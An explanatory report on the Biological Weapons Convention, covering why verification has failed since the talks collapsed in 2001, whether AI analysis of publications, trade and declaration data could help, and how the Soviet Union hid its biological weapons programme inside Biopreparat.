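# Whether AI-enabled monitoring could verify the ban on biological weapons

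## What does the ban forbid, and what would verifying it mean?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bars its members from developing, making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring biological and toxin weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful ends. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 189 states have joined, and it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons, so a state could build and store them without breaking it.

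The treaty provides no inspectors or other means of checking whether members comply, and no international body has the standing task of doing so. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of checks and gave up in 2001. In September 2025 US President Donald Trump proposed to fill this gap with artificial intelligence (AI), promising the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*). The question is whether machine-learning systems that search papers, trade records, satellite images and laboratory data could give other states good grounds for believing that a member is complying with the ban, or for suspecting that it is not.

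### Article I and the general purpose criterion

In Article I, the core of the treaty, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes, other biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" in peaceful work. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. It does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, but members accepted at a 1996 review conference that the treaty prohibits this too, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

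Article I sets a test, usually called the general purpose criterion, instead of listing forbidden germs. In the legal commentary *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (January 2021), Tuzmukhamedov describes this test as one of type, quantity and purpose. A state that holds a dangerous organism breaches the treaty only if no peaceful purpose explains why it has that organism in that quantity.

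A fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions, can be used for lawful or forbidden purposes. Vaccine factories use them routinely. If a company grows a disease-causing bacterium in one, kills it and makes a vaccine from it, that is lawful because the treaty permits prophylactic work. If the army then takes over the plant and grows the same bacterium in the same tank to fill weapons, the state has broken Article I. A visitor who saw the tank in use both times might notice no difference.

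The treaty permits a wide range of defensive work. Tuzmukhamedov includes vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and filtration systems, and notes that the treaty gives no general definition of "peaceful purposes" and does not ban research into defences against biological weapons. A defence laboratory may therefore handle agents that an attacker would want. UNIDIR describes a growing "grey zone" of such work, where governments disagree about what still counts as defensive.

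One advantage of basing the ban on intent is that it does not go out of date. *The INTENT Framework* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025) credits this focus with keeping the treaty adaptable as biology changed. Lists go out of date more easily. *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) points out that scientists can now alter seemingly harmless organisms into deadly ones, so governments relying on a watchlist of known pathogens may feel safer than they are. But a ban based on intent is harder to check, because an inspector applying Article I has to find out what somebody intends rather than look for items on a list.

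That is hard because nearly all the materials, equipment and knowledge involved are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or hostile ends. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, quotes the Netherlands as saying in 1992 that "none of us is naive enough" to expect a building with a sign announcing a centre for biological weapons. Any offensive programme would have a peaceful explanation ready and would be surrounded by legitimate work. According to an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA (2023), some 17,000 institutions published on biology in 2022, and more than 15,000 separate applicants sought biotechnology patents. Even among the laboratories with the highest level of containment, of which Revill counts 51 in operation, about half are smaller than a tennis court. Watching those 51 would not be enough, because a threat could also come from laboratories at lower levels, as Zakaria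 and Naik note.

### What members can do about a suspicion

Britain, which wrote the first drafts of the treaty, never thought full verification was possible. A minister told disarmament negotiators in 1968 that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man to devise". The British draft of 1969 offered substitutes for full verification, but according to UNIDIR, the United States and the Soviet Union then drastically weakened them.

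Consultation is the mildest of the surviving provisions. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate to solve any problems that arise, and since 1980 any member has had the right to call a meeting of experts open to all. Cuba called one in 1997, accusing the United States of having spread *Thrips palmi*, an insect pest that had ravaged the potato crop in Matanzas province the previous December. Both governments put their case and were satisfied with how the other members handled it, but the meeting did not establish whether the accusation was true. Article V gives nobody the power to enter a laboratory, demand its records or deliver a verdict.

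A member that believes another is in breach can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, with whatever evidence it has. The Council may then investigate, and members must cooperate if it does. The British draft would have sent complaints about the use of biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The final text sends them to the Council instead, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an inquiry into themselves or an ally. According to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever invoked the article, in 2022. Accusers are also expected to bring evidence before any investigation, when they will have little against a state that has hidden its breach well.

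When nobody is alleging a violation, the members still have confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are annual reports agreed in 1986 and due by 15 April. UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* says they cover research centres and laboratories, biodefence programmes, outbreaks of disease, publication of results, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Tuzmukhamedov calls the reports politically binding and Smith and colleagues call them voluntary, but the difference matters little in practice because a government that sends nothing faces no penalty. A government may also restrict its report to other members, which keeps it from outside researchers. Shearer and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), criticise low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis. Because each state describes itself, a CBM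 report can show only what the government is willing to declare, and nobody can tell a false report from a true one without comparing it with other information.

The UN has one investigative tool of its own, separate from the BWC. Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, who can send a team to the site. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains that governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, which the Secretary-General draws on when a case arises because there is no standing staff of investigators. The Security Council cannot veto the start of an investigation, which is an advantage over Article VI. But the mechanism covers only alleged use, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a state suspected only of developing or storing biological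 weapons.

### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Members of the BWC have never agreed on what "verification" means, and some of the dispute over whether it is possible comes from people using the word differently. In this report, monitoring means collecting and analysing data. Verification is the broader process of gathering and weighing evidence to judge whether a state is complying with the treaty. Compliance means that the state is in fact meeting its obligations.

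Suppose a microbiology institute that used to publish dozens of papers a year stops publishing while buying more equipment. Noticing this is monitoring, which a computer program could do. Verification would begin with the follow-up. Other governments might look up the institute in the state's CBM report, ask for an explanation under Article V and, if some future agreement allowed it, send inspectors. The institute might have signed a confidential contract with a drug company, or it might be working on weapons. Revill expects the decision about which explanation to believe to be political, because the evidence will often fall far short of "beyond reasonable doubt" and governments will also draw on their own intelligence. In this view, data collection can be fairly objective if everyone has agreed on the methods, but the final judgement cannot be objective in the same way.

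Revill lists silence from a laboratory among the warning signs he adapts from a 2013 British paper, along with clandestine purchases of dual-use equipment and repeated refusals to answer questions under Article V. Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Many governments, for example, file incomplete reports because the official responsible is overworked.

*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) adopts a definition under which a verification system should give members "an increased level of assurance" that others are complying, and should investigate alleged breaches promptly, effectively and impartially. A system could meet the first requirement and still miss some violators, provided that it left members better informed than before. Much of the disagreement about verifying the BWC is between people who would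 accept that standard and people who think a system that can miss a serious programme is worse than none, because it could certify a violator as compliant.

Zakaria and Naik would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale from full compliance to deliberate breach, arguing that some governments fall short because they lack money or trained staff. A scale suits duties such as passing national laws, which Article IV requires and a state can partly fulfil. It suits Article I less well, because a secret weapons programme either exists or does not, though outsiders may only ever have degrees of confidence about it.

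### Why chemicals are easier to count

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, have accepted the checks that the BWC lacks. They declare their stocks and relevant industrial activity, allow routine inspections of plants and pay for a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Revill puts the OPCW's 2023 budget at about $81 million. About $32 million of that went on verification and inspections, which covered 162 inspections among other things. The BWC had a four-person support unit, which together with the year's meetings cost around $2.1 million.

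How the materials behave explains the contrast better than the general purpose criterion does, since the CWC also defines its weapons by purpose. A chemical plant turns measurable inputs into measurable outputs. If its books show that it bought a hundred tonnes of an ingredient and used eighty, inspectors can ask about the other twenty, and that amount will not grow on its own. Specialists call this material accountancy, and nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium.

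Counting material does not work for organisms, because they replicate. Even if a laboratory accounted for every vial in its freezer, no one could tell from the figures how much somebody had grown from one of them. Many of the organisms also occur in nature, so a stock need not begin with a recorded purchase. Smaller quantities matter too. Poli notes in *Chemical and Biological Weapons’ Disarmament* that microbes multiply inside the host, so a biological weapon does not depend on large-scale production as a chemical one does. Toxins are a partial exception because, like chemicals, they are not alive and cannot reproduce.

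UNIDIR concludes that biology "defies material accountancy", and quotes a 2019 British working paper that describes compliance with the BWC as a matter of "transparency, insight and candour" more than of counting fermenters. That conclusion is reasonable for accountancy, but it does not show that every kind of routine inspection would be useless. The physical difference is also only part of the explanation. Poli adds a political reason, which is that governments insisted on strict checks for chemical weapons because they considered those weapons the more practical military option. Other arms treaties of the same period as the BWC also had checks. The United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other's strategic nuclear forces with satellites, radar and seismic instruments, without entering the other's territory. A satellite photograph of a vaccine plant's roof, however, would not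 show what the plant is for.

### What AI-enabled monitoring would consist of

An AI-based monitoring system would start with streams of data. Smith and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mention open-source information (anything anyone may lawfully obtain), satellite imagery, scientific publications and CBM reports. They also discuss suggestions to use social media, early drafts of papers and collections of genetic data. Machine-learning models would search these sources for patterns or anomalies, and human analysts would review anything the models flagged and decide whether to pursue it.

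CBM reports come as scanned pages, electronic forms and free text, which makes it tedious to compare one year with the next. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could extract each facility's name and activities, put them into a single table and flag any laboratory that was listed last year but not this year. Smith and colleagues envision a government checking its own report this way before submitting it, but analysts elsewhere could run the same comparison on any report they were allowed to see. A missing laboratory may have closed or changed its name, or an official may have forgotten to list it. The model would help by finding such discrepancies among thousands of pages that nobody would otherwise have compared.

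The case for AI looks most plausible in reading and combining large amounts of information. Some 17,000 institutions publish on biology, and people cannot read everything they produce. Revill argues that tools which prove little on their own could build confidence when analysts combine them, a task well suited to software. It is much less clear whether software can determine the purpose of research. Smith and colleagues warn that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same in form, and that much of the available data is incomplete and easy to misread without context. They regard AI models as aids to human analysts. In March 2026, they judged the approach to be largely conceptual in biology, while researchers in the nuclear field were already exploring machine learning for safeguards.

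The BWC also has no body that could receive a model's findings and no agreed procedures by which an accused state could contest them. If a model flagged a suspicious laboratory, the government using the model would have the same formal options under the treaty as Cuba did in 1997. It could call a meeting or go to the Security Council.

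## Why did governments abandon verification in 2001?

The governments that wrote the BWC left out inspections partly because they expected inspections to fail and partly because they thought little depended on them. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do so. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons. Britain wanted a treaty on biological weapons alone, so that a ban would not have to wait for agreement on chemical weapons, which armies took more seriously. A state that gives up a weapon of little use loses little if another state cheats, so a ban without inspections can seem acceptable.

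There was also hardly anything to inspect. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) points out that the United States had already announced the destruction of its stockpile by the time of the negotiations, and that no other state admitted to having one. The later chemical treaty covered stocks and factories that governments had acknowledged, so someone had to monitor their destruction.

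Members of the BWC therefore had to police one another. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the drafters assumed that governments would detect breaches through their own intelligence gathering. This favored countries with satellites and spies.

Rosenberg's article *Allergic Reaction*, from the summer of 2001, traces doubts about the treaty to its first years, when people began to see that biotechnology could produce new and more effective weapons. By the early 1990s governments also knew that Iraq and the Soviet Union had run large programmes. At the BWC's 1991 review conference, some members wanted to start negotiating a system of checks. The United States blocked them, arguing that verification was extremely difficult at best and that an international body certainly could not achieve it. It would agree only to a technical study, which became known as VEREX.

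### VEREX and its 21 measures

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, chaired by the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth. The experts looked for measures that could be used to determine whether a state was breaking Article I. They judged each measure by how much good information it would yield, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. They also considered the staff, equipment and money it would require, its legal implications, and its effect on research and business secrets. The group's report (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, 1993) covers twelve measures that work from outside a facility and nine that need access to it.

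An AI system using public data would rely mostly on the off-site measures. The experts considered nearly all of these measures somewhat useful but found a serious weakness in each.

| Off-site measure | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning publications | Unintrusive and fairly cheap; helps in choosing sites to inspect | Gives a partial picture, since laboratories do not publish everything |
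| Scanning legislation | Gives background on dual-use activities | A missing law is no sign of a breach |
| Trade and production data | Helps in choosing sites and explaining dual-use work | Very large volume; goes out of date quickly; partly confidential |
| Information sharing between governments | May point to undeclared activity | Depends on goodwill; errors can cause needless alarm |
| Scientific exchange visits | Make research more open | Cover only agreed subjects; may expose business secrets |
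| Declarations | Provide a baseline that can reveal irregularities | No state is likely to declare a forbidden activity |
| Satellites | Cover wide areas; can check other information | Biological work has no distinct outward signs |
| Aircraft | May help at open-air test sites | Low chance of detecting a breach; disputes over sovereignty |
| Sensors outside a site | May help at open-air test sites | Cannot tell forbidden from permitted work |
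| Sampling near a site | Some value near open-air test sites | High risk of false results in both directions |
| Observation from outside | Can pick up local disease or environmental damage | Says little about the work inside |
| Auditing records away from the site | Helps build a picture of normal activity | May be too shallow for any firm conclusion |

Some of these weaknesses arose because verification required so much labour. In 1993, an organisation would have needed specialists, a database and a budget for translators to follow the scientific literature, and the experts thought that processing declarations might also take a lot of staff. Software can now do much of that work at little cost. Other weaknesses, such as the lack of outward signs for a satellite to photograph, had nothing to do with labour.

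The nine on-site measures were exchange visits under international arrangements, interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing, sampling, medical examination, and continuous monitoring by instruments or by resident staff. Inspectors inside a plant can ask about a discrepancy and examine the equipment in question, which is impossible by satellite. On-site access also raised objections, chiefly over cost, the technical difficulty of identifying agents, and the protection of commercial and military secrets. The experts had a little evidence on commercial secrets, because Canada, the Netherlands and Britain had held trial inspections and reported that the access they gave had not compromised confidentiality.

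The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was in breach. They then examined five sample combinations to see whether any achieved more than its measures did separately. One combined declarations, information sharing, satellite pictures and visual inspection. If a satellite picture showed a building that a state had not declared, for example, inspectors could visit it. The experts concluded that some combinations might make it easier to tell forbidden work from permitted work, but warned that combining measures could not remove some limitations and could make others worse.

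Governments drew opposite lessons from the experts' study. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive" and says the study mainly served as a placeholder for countries waiting for American policy to change. Rosenberg stresses the experts' conclusion that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. Both readings fit the report, which the experts had to adopt by consensus. They admitted that the effectiveness of the 21 measures was difficult to assess, and they did not estimate how often any combination of measures would catch a violator or accuse an innocent state, which politicians would have wanted to know when deciding whether to build a verification system.

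### A mandate with something for everyone

American policy changed after Bill Clinton became president in 1993. According to Ward, Clinton's officials still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC, but they thought a weaker agreement could deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994 a special conference of BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Pearson and colleagues quote the American proposal for the group's mandate, which called for mandatory measures, including on-site measures at short notice.

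The final mandate had four parts. Western countries wanted two of them, measures to promote compliance and stronger versions of the existing confidence-building measures. Russia insisted on a third, about "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on a fourth about Article X, in which members promise to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, any participant could hold up the whole protocol until it was satisfied with the part it cared about.

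The group began negotiating in 1995, again under Tóth. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked the wording in dispute. By 2001 the text was 343 pages long and still full of brackets, so on 30 March Tóth issued his own 218-page compromise, the composite text.

### How the composite text would have worked

The system would have started with declarations. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, describe what members would have had to report. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, each would have described any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date when it became bound by the BWC, along with its defensive work over the previous ten years. After that it would have made a declaration every year by 30 April, covering:

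- its national biodefence programme and the larger facilities in it;
- laboratories with the highest level of containment;
- high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres that had made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified a listed agent;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size;
- facilities doing specified kinds of work with listed agents and toxins;
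- specified production facilities.

Under the thresholds, a state would have had to declare a high-containment laboratory of 120 square metres that had modified a listed microbe, but one of 80 square metres doing the same work only if it met another criterion. The list of agents was used only to decide what a state had to report. The drafters wrote into the text that unlisted agents could matter too, which kept the general purpose criterion intact.

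The protocol's new international organisation would then have chosen declared facilities at random for "transparency visits". A team of up to four people could have stayed for up to two days. The host would have controlled what they saw, the team could not have taken samples, and no country would have received more than seven such visits a year. Assuming 2,500 declared facilities worldwide, Pearson and colleagues calculated that about 90 of them, or 3.6 per cent, would get a visit in any year. If all of them had the same chance, each facility would have waited an average of about 28 years between visits and had roughly a 30 per cent chance of a visit in any ten-year period.

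A separate procedure dealt with declarations that looked wrong or incomplete, including those that seemed to omit a facility. Other members could write to the state concerned, then call a consultative meeting, then ask for a clarification visit. The visit was initially voluntary, but the Executive Council, a committee of member states, could make it compulsory.

Investigations would have been the last resort, and any member could have requested one. A field investigation would have gone to the site of a suspected biological attack or a suspicious disease outbreak. A facility investigation would have inspected a particular site, whether or not the state had declared it. The Executive Council could have voted to stop a request, but no country would have had a veto, unlike in the Security Council. The accused state could still have refused entry, but Rosenberg argues that refusal would have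 heightened suspicion and brought intense surveillance by other governments.

### The American case, and the replies to it

In the plenary debate of 23 and 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the negotiations supported the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. The next day Ambassador Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text "even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not endorse further negotiations along these lines either.

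Mahley's central claim was that the protocol "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance". His government estimated that thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of facilities in the United States alone were potentially relevant to the treaty, and they kept opening, closing and moving. He argued that members would declare an almost random selection of these facilities, and that inspectors would visit a random subset of those declared, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. A tougher protocol would not have satisfied him either, because American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield "useful, accurate, or complete information".

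Pearson and colleagues answered that the negotiators had picked out only the most relevant facilities rather than trying to list every one that could be misused. National surveys suggested that these were few: 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 in the five Nordic countries together. But these figures covered only facilities that met the text's criteria, whereas Mahley was counting all those that could be misused. A state could accurately declare every relevant facility and still run a weapons programme in one that fell below the thresholds.

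Mahley's critics made a stronger case when they argued that he should have compared the protocol with the BWC as it stood, which had patchy voluntary reports and no agreed way to check them. No arms treaty's inspection system provides complete information, so incompleteness alone could not be a reason to reject this one. Under the chemical treaty, which Mahley treated as a success, inspectors planned to visit only 8 per cent of one important class of declared plants in 2000, and about 0.1 per cent of the largest class.

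Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, thought that Mahley was attacking a claim nobody had made. In American usage, a treaty is verifiable if others can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat. She agreed that the protocol would fail that test, as Mahley had when he told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected an "effectively verifiable" BWC from the talks. He testified that it had wanted more openness about dual-use facilities because openness could complicate cheating. The two sides therefore agreed about what inspections could detect, but disagreed about whether deterrence without reliable detection was worth having.

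Rosenberg's argument for deterrence draws on Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, whose ordinary business explains its purchases. If it has to declare that plant, visitors may notice inconsistencies. The government may then prefer a secret site, where it loses the commercial cover and any sign of activity could lead to questions or an investigation. On this view, visits can deter a weapons program without finding proof, because they make the most convenient hiding place risky.

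This is plausible, but the text supported it only weakly. A confident government might have risked a 30 per cent chance of a visit in ten years, especially as the visit would be short and under the host's control. Rosenberg also cited the UN inspectors in Iraq, who quickly learned to spot inconsistencies between a site's stated purpose and its equipment, but they had far wider powers than a team of four on a two-day visit. Mahley added that because so many relevant facilities would legitimately go undeclared, a cheat could move into one without looking suspicious. Rosenberg replied that the United States had itself insisted on loopholes for biodefence laboratories, opposed declaring any production plants except vaccine plants, and secured the ban on sampling during visits. The text was still weak, but she was right that much of the weakness came from American demands.

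The United States also worried that the protocol would give false reassurance. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the BWC's review conference in November 2001 that it would have given cheats a "safe harbor" and a "stamp of approval". Pearson, Dando and Sims replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002) that a state with a secret programme would probably not join the protocol, because joining would raise its chance of exposure. They may be right, but then the protocol's visits would take place only in countries with nothing to hide, which weakens the case for them. Refusal to join would be the warning sign, and a poor one, because states stay out of treaties for many reasons.

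The objection about biodefence was that the United States had the largest declared programme and so had the most to lose. Mahley argued that rules exempting many defence laboratories would let a cheat hide work in the exempt ones, while rules covering every laboratory would expose sensitive information, presumably including gaps in a country's defences. Pearson and colleagues replied that the declarations did not require states to reveal vulnerabilities or any national security information, and that the United States already published more about its biodefence than anyone else. Any verification system faces Mahley's dilemma, but he did not show that this text failed to resolve it, and he named no provision that would have harmed biodefence.

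He was more specific about business secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal an efficient process. A company that hid such details might look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. His critics had their strongest evidence on this point. Other countries had held about a dozen practice visits, including visits to vaccine plants and two biodefence facilities, and reported little risk to secrets. The US Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with a maximum of seven visits under the protocol. Mahley had told Congress in 2000 that he was confident of protecting biological facilities as well as chemical ones by the time a protocol was ready. But an inspector from a company's own regulator differs from a foreign visitor who may know its competitors, and the United States had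 reported no practice visits of its own.

Finally, Mahley objected that the protocol threatened export controls, especially the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate their restrictions on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Other delegations had demanded that the group be abolished, but the composite text did not meet this demand. Under Article 7, members had to regulate their transfers, and Rosenberg read its export guidelines as leaving each state full discretion. The objection was mistaken as a criticism of the text, but it made more sense as a fear about what Washington would still have to concede before everyone signed.

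Pearson and colleagues also doubted that the American complaints were as old as Mahley said. By their count, the United States had submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and in 1998 it had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent staff. Rosenberg attributed the rejection to the ideology of George W. Bush's administration, which had also turned against the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This explanation fits the pattern of the time, but it does not account for why officials had been so divided under Clinton. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a later reflection on the talks that a protocol "was never a priority objective" for senior political leaders in the US executive branch.

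### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward thinks the 1994 mandate had doomed the talks because it gave governments that meant to weaken the BWC a place in the protocol. He was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had a reputation to defend, but he gives much more detail than Mahley about what other countries wanted.

Russia came first on Ward's list. In 1995 it proposed that the protocol define more than a dozen of the convention's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted threshold quantities for dangerous agents. A facility holding less would count as compliant, whatever it intended to do with the agent. Ward suspected that Russia wanted to protect an illicit programme of its own, partly because it also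 wanted to leave decisions on investigations to the Security Council, where it had a veto, and to exclude evidence from defectors.

The dispute over exports was just as serious. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace national export controls with common rules, which Ward said would have created "a proliferator's paradise". An exporting country would have had to grant a licence whenever the buyer's government promised that the use would be peaceful. If the exporter refused, the buyer could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would have been binding. To win, the exporter would have had to show that the buyer was doing forbidden work, which in practice meant handing over secret intelligence and revealing how it was obtained. Members would also have had to dissolve arrangements such as the Australia Group.

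The composite text left out nearly all of this, and the countries concerned objected at once. Russia said the text did not satisfy the mandate on definitions, and both Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. On 4 May 2001, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text, with all its bracketed passages. Ward concludes that Western governments would have had to accept a harmful protocol or abandon the negotiations, and that the United States was merely the first to abandon them.

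Other evidence suggests that agreement was closer than this. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks from Geneva, reported that the Non-Aligned countries were split, with Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcoming the text. Nine countries had jointly demanded binding export rules in May. If more than 50 of about 55 participants backed the text as a basis for agreement in July, several of those nine must have been among them. Ward himself notes that China and some of the more radical Non-Aligned countries had challenged the chairmen's texts that led to the chemical treaty and the nuclear test ban, then settled for concessions, though he believed that the opposition was broader and fiercer this time. Countries that backed the text as a basis for agreement might also not have signed it, and a country could praise it at little risk if it expected the United States to block it. Rosenberg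 similarly wrote that American silence in the spring had let the critics shelter behind the United States.

Nobody can now settle what would have happened. Ward shows convincingly that several governments could have vetoed the protocol, but not that any of them would have done so if all the others had been united, which they never were. The European Union wanted something close to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States wanted less, and American agencies argued among themselves over the question from 1995 to 2000.

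The Ad Hoc Group stopped work after July 2001, although nobody abolished its mandate. In November, President Bush proposed national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of conduct for scientists, among other steps, but no routine visits to facilities. Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when members set up a Working Group whose topics include it. They recorded that the new body was "without prejudice" to the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

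### Which of the obstacles were technical?

AI could help only with the technical reasons for the failure, the clearest of which was the number of facilities. Mahley saw no hope of an accurate inventory because there were too many laboratories and they changed too often. VEREX had the same problem with publications and trade data, which experts could manage only by narrowing the search. An AI system that processes all the available data and updates its list every week could plausibly produce a better inventory than governments thought possible in 2001, at least of the facilities that leave public traces. It could also compare that inventory with declarations to find the omissions that the clarification procedure was meant to address.

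Mahley's other technical objection was that inspectors could stand inside a facility and still not learn what it was for. A better inventory would not have answered this. More data might help if it included context that a visitor lacks, such as a laboratory's past work, suppliers and customers. Neither side in 2001 could test whether that would be enough to infer a facility's purpose.

Most of the remaining obstacles were political. Software could not have resolved Iran's objections to the Australia Group, Russia's objections to investigations of outbreaks, or the disagreements among American agencies. Nor could it have secured the votes of the US Senate, which had attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Secrecy was partly a technical problem, since better inspection methods can reveal less confidential information, but governments also have to trust that their secrets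 are protected.

Some technical improvements would have made political agreement harder. Mahley complained that random visits would send inspectors mostly to harmless places. An AI system that ranked facilities by suspicion could direct inspectors to the more suspicious ones. But Pearson and colleagues defended random visits because they saw no prospect of a treaty that sorted its members into suspects and others. A ranking would do that openly, and the countries whose facilities ranked near the top would have a say in whether to adopt the system.

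## How did the Soviet Union hide its programme?

At the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. About three months later the Soviet Union signed the BWC and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official texts and membership records. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the violation from 1975, when the treaty came into force, and says that nobody outside Russia knows if or when the programme closed.

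Most of what historians know comes from people who worked in the programme's civilian half. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for a history published in 2012. Zilinskas (2016) cautions in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that even the civilian half's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions, so accounts of its motives are partly guesswork.

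He traces the expansion largely to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov saw that the leadership would pay to catch up if he presented genetic engineering as a military need. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he complained that nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

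Soviet officials also doubted, or said they doubted, that the United States had given up its own weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. Until mid-1971, American agencies had themselves used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that this did not affect the Soviet decision. But the BWC contained nothing that would have let a Soviet official with sincere doubts settle the question.

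### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The Soviet leadership hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 and 1974 that looked like a state biotechnology enterprise. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). A general ran Biopreparat under the ultimate control of the Ministry of Defence, which also kept its own older laboratories running. But Biopreparat recruited through the science academies and the health ministry, and its scientists were the kind who would have joined the drug industry in other countries. In 1974 the government also launched a genuine national programme to use biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which would have given any new institute a plausible civilian purpose.

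Estimates of the programme's size differ partly because people count different things. Davis puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000 or more at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 in the Ministry of Defence's laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists counts only 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists as experts on deadly pathogens. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities for the whole programme, including those of the agriculture and health ministries. Davis counts 52 sites for Biopreparat alone, including workshops and garages.

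Leitenberg and Davis roughly agree on production capacity. Leitenberg writes that the plants could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, and Davis writes of hundreds of tons at each of at least nine sites. They disagree about delivery. Davis reports that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, while Leitenberg found no evidence that any such warhead existed. Outsiders cannot settle this while the military's records stay closed.

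Much of that capacity was deliberately kept idle. At least seven or eight plants were meant to make weapons only if the country mobilised for an expected major war with the United States. In peacetime they could do civilian work or very little, so an inspector looking for a large stock of weapons might have found none there. The state kept some stocks, but from November 1986 Politburo officials discussed destroying them while keeping everything else, and the destruction apparently began in late 1989. Destroying the stocks would have removed the most incriminating evidence while preserving the ability to replace them.

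Secrecy kept most people inside the system from understanding what they were part of. Zilinskas explains that the programme was classified above nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and that very few officials held the special clearance it required. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy and weapons, but the two volumes that resulted do not contain the word "biological". A Western agency could therefore have recruited a well-placed source on the General Staff and still learned nothing about the programme.

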